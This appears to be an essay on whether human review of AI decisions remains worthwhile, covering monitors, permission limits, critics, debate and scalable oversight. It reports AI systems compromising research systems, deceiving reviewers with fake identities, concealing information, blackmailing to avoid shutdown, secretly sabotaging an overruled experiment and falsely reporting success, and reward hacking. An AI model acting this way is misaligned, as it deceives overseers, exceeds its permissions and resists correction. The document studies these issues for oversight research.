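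OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that tests before deployment hadn't revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it. Some sequences of actions led to results that nobody would have approved, although each step could look acceptable by itself. A reviewer who approves one step at a time could easily miss the problem.

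More serious incidents followed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI writes that the models, which had reduced safeguards, took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models also attacked real people and organizations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

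Sometimes the AI targets or misleads the people who are supposed to check its work. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026) describes a case in which AI models created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior during training or evaluation. In one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints*, an agent wrote itself a reminder to conceal information that didn't match. In another, a model told itself to invent missing data. A reviewer who saw only the finished report might have no reason to doubt it.

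Controlled simulations make it easier to compare models. In 2025, researchers reported that some models would blackmail a user in simulations to avoid shutdown. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), put 12 models in a simulated AI company where the project leader had overruled the model's objection to an experiment. Each model was tested 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but many of them did so openly, stopping or changing the work without permission and telling the team.

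Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario to find failures, so these figures don't show how often models would do this in normal use. It's also unclear how much the models were reacting to the test itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. Models may also suspect a test without mentioning it, and could then behave either better or worse than in real use.

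This evidence mostly concerns agents that use tools for long tasks, so it hardly applies to a bail score calculated from a short list of facts. Many of the agents also seem to have been trying too hard to finish their assigned task rather than pursuing an unrelated goal. That still counts against premise 4, because a company that asks an agent to solve a problem also wants it to stay within its permissions. An agent that solves the problem by exceeding them isn't serving the company's full purpose.

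### Whether a human reviewer would notice

The obvious reply is that an ordinary reviewer would rarely catch harmful recommendations from an AI that conceals what it is doing. She may be good at spotting normal errors, but the AI can make its actions look like routine work. If she catches almost none of the harmful recommendations, the possibility of disaster doesn't justify the time she spends or the correct recommendations she overrides.

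Automated monitoring may do better. METR found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so it thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that an AI monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. It flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately and found others they might have missed. The figures are the company's own, predate the July incidents, and can't include problems that both the monitor and the employees missed.

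An OpenAI alignment blog post reports that AI can identify misaligned behavior from people's reactions in a conversation, even when those people don't realize anything is wrong, and that more capable models were better at this.

A monitor could make a reviewer unnecessary even if she would be worth having without one. Suppose one recommendation in 2,500 is harmful, with the same costs as before, so harmful recommendations lose 0.4 of a decision's value on average. The monitor's figures here are invented:

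| Safeguard | Harm prevented per decision | Cost per decision | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who catches 10% | 0.04 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| Monitor that catches 80% | 0.32 | 0.001 | +0.319 |
| Adding the reviewer to the monitor | 0.008 | 0.02 | −0.012 |

The last row assumes that the reviewer catches a tenth of what the monitor misses. If she caught more than a quarter, perhaps because she has information from outside the computer system, she would be worth keeping. Her review could matter a lot if the monitor is similar to the AI it watches, since both might overlook the same problem.

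An organization can also limit the damage an AI can do. If an agent can't spend more than a certain amount or change anything that staff can't restore, the worst recommendation might do 100 decisions' worth of damage instead of 1,000. A reviewer who catches one in ten harmful recommendations would then improve outcomes overall only if more than one recommendation in 500 were harmful.

These safeguards still need people, but mostly for work other than approving each decision. OpenAI's newer monitor for long tasks can pause a session and prompt the user to look more closely, which puts the user on the loop. Other people have to set the agent's permissions, investigate alerts and decide when to withdraw a model. They examine far fewer cases than a reviewer who approves every recommendation, so they can spend much longer on each.

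A person can also learn more by asking the AI questions than by reading its report. In one of the simulated runs described by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made an experiment ineffective and then reported that it had finished successfully. When the project leader asked whether the experiment had used the approved materials and whether the summary had left out any changes, the model admitted what it had done. Her questions took little time and didn't require her to read the code, but they worked only because the model answered truthfully.

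## Whether people can oversee AI advisers more capable than themselves

A project leader who couldn't have designed an experiment herself can still ask the AI the right question and discover that it has spoiled the experiment. Reviewers rely on several abilities, and AI may overtake them in some long before others. Premise 5 of the argument against review treats human ability as a single thing that AI either exceeds or doesn't. The premise predicts that as AI improves, it will outperform reviewers at more tasks, they will miss more of its errors, and their time will be better spent elsewhere.

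### Producing, checking and specifying

Producing an answer means working it out, checking an answer means finding out whether someone else's is right, and specifying means saying what would count as right.

Checking a formal proof can take far less ability than finding it. Mathematicians can write proofs in a language so exact that a small program can verify every step. An AI might write a 100,000-line proof that no mathematician could have found, and the program could still confirm that it was valid. The mathematician only has to trust the small program and state the theorem correctly.

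The hard part can be stating correctly what the AI must prove. Suppose a reviewer asks for a proof that a program sorts lists, and defines this as "the output is always in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that definition. The proof is valid, but the reviewer forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input.

A long plan is harder to check than a short one. Suppose an AI proposes merging the emergency departments of three hospitals over ten years. A manager can compare the building costs with contractors' quotes, but she can't find out how many nurses will leave in the sixth year until then. If the plan depends on 20 separate assumptions and she judges each one correctly 95 percent of the time, she will get all 20 right only about 36 percent of the time.

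Checking the facts may not be enough to settle a policy choice. Suppose the AI correctly forecasts that the merger will shorten the average wait by 20 minutes and lengthen ambulance journeys from outlying villages by 15. The manager could confirm both figures and still not know whether to approve the plan, because she hasn't decided how much the villagers' longer journeys matter compared with the shorter average wait.

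Premise 1 is mainly about producing answers, while premise 2 is about checking them. People may still be able to check AI that produces better answers than they do if checking is a different and easier job, but often it isn't. A judge checking a bail program's advice can do little except estimate the defendant's risk herself. AI checkers have the same problem. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) explains that a checker that tries to redo a complex task often makes about as many errors as the original system. Its method is instead to ask narrow questions about the claims most likely to be wrong. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for decisions that a reviewer can check only by redoing the whole task.

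### Critics that point out flaws

Researchers have tried to help people check AI answers by giving them an AI helper, an approach they call scalable or amplified oversight. The simplest helper is a critic, an AI that looks for flaws in another AI's answer. A reviewer might read a 500-line program without finding its error. If a critic flags a possible failure on negative numbers, she can check by running the program on one.

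Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics in experiments where weaker AI models stood in for the human judge. A stronger model solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was right. In some runs, the judge also heard from a critic.

Adding the critic made judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in three of the five pairings, raising their scores by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, and a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. In one of the three pairings, the stronger model could solve 62.5 percent of the logic puzzles and the judge only 12.5 percent, and the critic raised the judge's score by 14 points.

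In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and adding it made no difference to the result. The judges in those pairings also checked much less themselves once they had a critique. A critic therefore seems to help only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks its claims, although five pairings are too few to show that this holds generally.

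AI critics also object to correct answers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that elaborate instructions can make AI reviewers more likely to criticize correct code or defend wrong verdicts persuasively. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a critic objects to 80 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. It then makes 40 justified objections and 95 mistaken ones. Accepting them all would lower accuracy, but a human reviewer who can test each objection has only 135 cases to examine instead of 1,000.

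### Helping people check facts

For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked paid raters whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and the average rater 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for a majority vote of raters. Using the majority vote for those sentences, a form of selective review, raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

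The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's output for these doubtful sentences. The only version that clearly helped included the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, this version raised raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent, and when the verdict was wrong, raters did no worse than without help. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86 percent when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong.

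With the evidence-only version, people and AI together reached 91.3 percent, better than either alone. Such a gain is rare when the AI is more accurate than people overall. But it took several raters per sentence, which would be expensive. The researchers could measure the gain only because other people had already established the right answers, so the experiment can't show whether such help works on questions that no person can settle.

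As raters gained practice, their average accuracy without help rose to 82.7 percent, and the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. An organization that uses this kind of help would have to keep testing whether its reviewers still benefit.

### Debate between two AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. If they disagree about whether a 200-page contract allows a sale, one might cite a ban in clause 14 and the other an exception in clause 30. The judge can then settle the question by reading those two clauses. Debate works only if false claims are harder to defend than to refute.

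Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether AI arguments help people judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

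The debates evidently corrected some mistaken beliefs, but they didn't make the judges reliable. The judges' final accuracy wasn't clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, since the percentages imply that only about 90 people judged these debates. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for the more confident ones, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

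The result for a single AI may matter more in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people at work usually review one model's answer. But the single AI in the experiment argued for the false statement half the time, which a good adviser wouldn't do.

Style also sways human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that tactics such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters two opposing versions of the fact-checker's output did not make them more accurate.

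Results with weaker AI judges are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Debate may be more useful for training AI than for reviewing individual answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on math problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions. The model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic. The judge could solve only 66.7 percent of the problems itself, so it helped train a model more accurate than itself. But without a word limit, the critic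 learned to win almost every time by writing longer critiques.

### Breaking a judgment into parts

A judgment too large for one person may consist of smaller questions that she can answer. *FineVerify* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can meet many of a question's requirements and fail only one or two, so checking each requirement separately can expose it. One AI model faithfully split all 30 sampled questions into their requirements, and another did so for 29 of the 30.

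The gains so far look modest. *DecomposeRL* (2026) describes an AI that checks factual claims by asking a series of smaller questions. It was 86.3 percent accurate on the kinds of claims it had trained on, 2.6 points better than the best method that didn't split the claims, and 69.8 percent accurate on other kinds, 1.3 points better. But it also leaves a list of questions and answers that a person can audit.

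Splitting a judgment into smaller questions can also hide something important. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which this approach helped with factual and reading questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered the subject of a conversation but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, each contract in the hospital plan could look sensible even if together they made all three hospitals dependent on one supplier.

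The answers to the parts may also share an error, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns. Suppose four studies support the claim that an AI is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all four are wrong is 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all rely on the same test and are wrong only when that test is faulty.

### Whether anyone can check the helper

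A person who can't judge an AI's answer may be no better at judging the AIs that help her evaluate it, whether they critique the answer, debate it or split up the question. If she uses another AI to check a helper, she has to trust that AI instead.

Some researchers propose that people check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help check a more capable one, and so on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one version, in which each model that has learned to predict human preferences helps train a more capable successor.

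Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated how well this might work using Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If an overseer's rating is D points below that of the AI she oversees, she succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A gap of 400 points leaves her a 1 in 11 chance. Adding intermediate AIs makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. In one of their examples, the final AI is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and has a 300-point advantage over her at the task of evading oversight. The formula then gives these results:

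| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 10 | 70% | 3% |

Two steps work best here, but even they usually fail. Engels and colleagues also used games between AI models to estimate the overseer's chance of success. When the AI was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, the chance was 51.7 percent for judging debates, 13.5 percent for identifying a hidden player in the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding malicious code, and 9.4 percent for stopping a simulated escape. The chances were lower when the AI being overseen was stronger. The games were highly simplified, and the AI was always trying to defeat its overseer, so these aren't success rates for overseeing ordinary advice.

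A reviewer doesn't have to trust an AI helper whose claims she can test. If a critic says that a program fails on negative numbers, she can run the program, whatever the critic's motives. Two AI debaters also have a reason to expose each other's errors, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge. Assistance can therefore help a person oversee work she couldn't review alone, as long as it ends in something she can check herself. This works well for a faulty program, but if ten AIs agree about how many nurses will leave in six years, she can't check their forecast until then.

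### Competition with institutions that drop review

People might be able to oversee AI and still stop doing so. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* argues that if AI becomes much better at making decisions, organizations will probably let it make most of them. People would then lose control of the future, which would turn out badly by human values. The page calls this an "x-risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. It cites a 2014 remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected people to find it harder and harder to control events directly once machines did nearly all productive work, including management and investment.

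Suppose two insurers each earn $4 per claim, and one starts paying $5 for a person to review each decision. It now loses $1 per claim and has to raise its prices, drop the review or go out of business. It might keep its customers at higher prices if the review visibly improved decisions, but under premise 5, review will do so less and less often. In 2024, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and several coauthors warned that such pressure might force companies, governments and militaries to cut back on "expensive human verification of AI decisions".

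Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies could use their wealth to oppose rules that protect human workers. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

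AI Impacts itself gives the main counterargument, which is that people don't generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them, such as a calculator. The comparison is weaker for AI that also decides what to calculate and what to do with the answer. But the number of decisions an AI makes is a poor measure of its power. Shareholders make almost none of a company's decisions, yet they can replace its directors. The weakest step in the original argument is therefore the one from AI making most decisions to people losing control.

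In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee also doubts that competition will eliminate human review. Banks and hospitals already put up with slow procedures because mistakes can harm them more than delays. Even if an AI could design a factory in five minutes, building it would take months or years. A month of review would lengthen a two-year project by only about 4 percent.

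One reader replied that a bodyguard can't wait for approval, especially if the attacker uses AI without human review. Lee accepts that combat is one of the harder cases. In his reply on Understanding AI, he says he expects militaries to let a drone choose when to fire at its assigned target, while people decide how many drones to send. That seems plausible as long as people have time to make the larger decisions. If both sides use AI to change their plans every few minutes, generals may have to either delegate those decisions too or react too late.

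Governments could reduce the pressure by requiring all competitors to keep the same human review. This is fairly easy among insurers in one country but much harder among rival states.

### Moving people from decisions to limits and audits

Lee doesn't think people should approve every step, partly because he soon developed approval fatigue when he used Claude Code, an AI programming agent. He prefers to limit which files an agent can reach, test its work, release changes gradually and keep the ability to undo them. Schneier similarly suggests that people decide on the rules, while machines apply them and send back the hard cases.

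Such proposals put people "over the loop", where they can also stop the system or reverse what it did. Readers of Understanding AI objected that a highly capable AI could break through technical limits or persuade people to approve its plans. The Hugging Face incident was a real example of an AI breaking through technical limits.

The arrangement can also fail if the AI supplies the information that people use to set and enforce the limits. Suppose a court lets a bail program release defendants as long as no more than 8 percent miss their court dates. The program also compiles the attendance statistics, and it counts people who turn up a week late as having attended. It reports that 7 percent missed their dates when the true rate is 11 percent, so the court doesn't know that the program has exceeded the limit.

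The court could discover this by having a clerk draw 300 cases at random from its own attendance register. On average, the clerk would find about 33 missed dates, rather than the 21 expected from the program's report. Shareholders have a similar problem because managers prepare the company's accounts, so outside auditors compare those accounts with bank records. If the AI had written all the records, the court could still change the limit but would have no good way to know when to.

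Forecasts are harder to check than statistics. If the program predicts that a limit of 6 percent would mean jailing 500 more people a year, the court can't look up the answer in a register, but it could try the lower limit in randomly chosen weeks and count the detentions. A government can't test a forecast about a war that way, so it may have to rely on the AI's forecast or act without one.

The power to stop an AI is also of little use if nobody else can do its work. A benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers can't switch off the program without stopping payments. The office also can't reverse everything the program does, since it can pay a wrongly refused claimant later but can't undo her eviction. It would need to keep enough trained staff to take over, and to delay any action it couldn't reverse.

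### Whether an AI could know people's values better than they do

Schneier expects people to keep making value judgments, because questions such as which immigration policy is right have no single correct answer. Jain and colleagues make the stronger claim that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. They add that values change, so AI would need to keep consulting people in new situations.

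People are often bad at stating what they want. Lee imagines a chief executive who sees the plans for a new factory and realizes she forgot to mention an important goal. He takes this as a reason to keep showing people proposals. But an AI that had worked with thousands of executives might have predicted the goal before she thought of it.

The argument against human review can also apply to questions of values. An AI might predict how a committee would vote on a proposal after a week of discussion, and act on the prediction without calling a meeting. If its predictions matched the committee's considered views better than the members' own first answers did, relying on those first answers would lead to decisions that the members themselves would consider worse after discussion.

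To check the predictions' accuracy, someone would have to compare them with committees' actual decisions, and keep doing so as values changed. A regular sample of real meetings might be enough, so people wouldn't have to approve every decision.

What the AI should predict is less clear. A committee member might give one answer today, another after reading about the subject, and a third after talking to a persuasive AI. Deciding which answer reflects her values is a value judgment. The AI could predict which one she would say reflects her values, but that choice might also depend on when and how someone asked her.

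Even a perfect prediction doesn't give anyone permission to act on it. Suppose a pollster could predict every election without error. If a country replaced its elections with his forecasts, it would get the same governments at first. But if he later made a mistake or started lying, there would be no votes to check his forecasts against.

People are therefore the authority on their own values in the sense that they are the source of the evidence about what they value and are entitled to decide how others may use it. That doesn't mean they always describe their values best or need to approve every choice. A woman may sensibly let an AI pick her pension fund by predicting what she would want, because she agreed to the arrangement and can end it. If a government replaced elections with predictions, its citizens would not have agreed to the arrangement and might be unable to end it.
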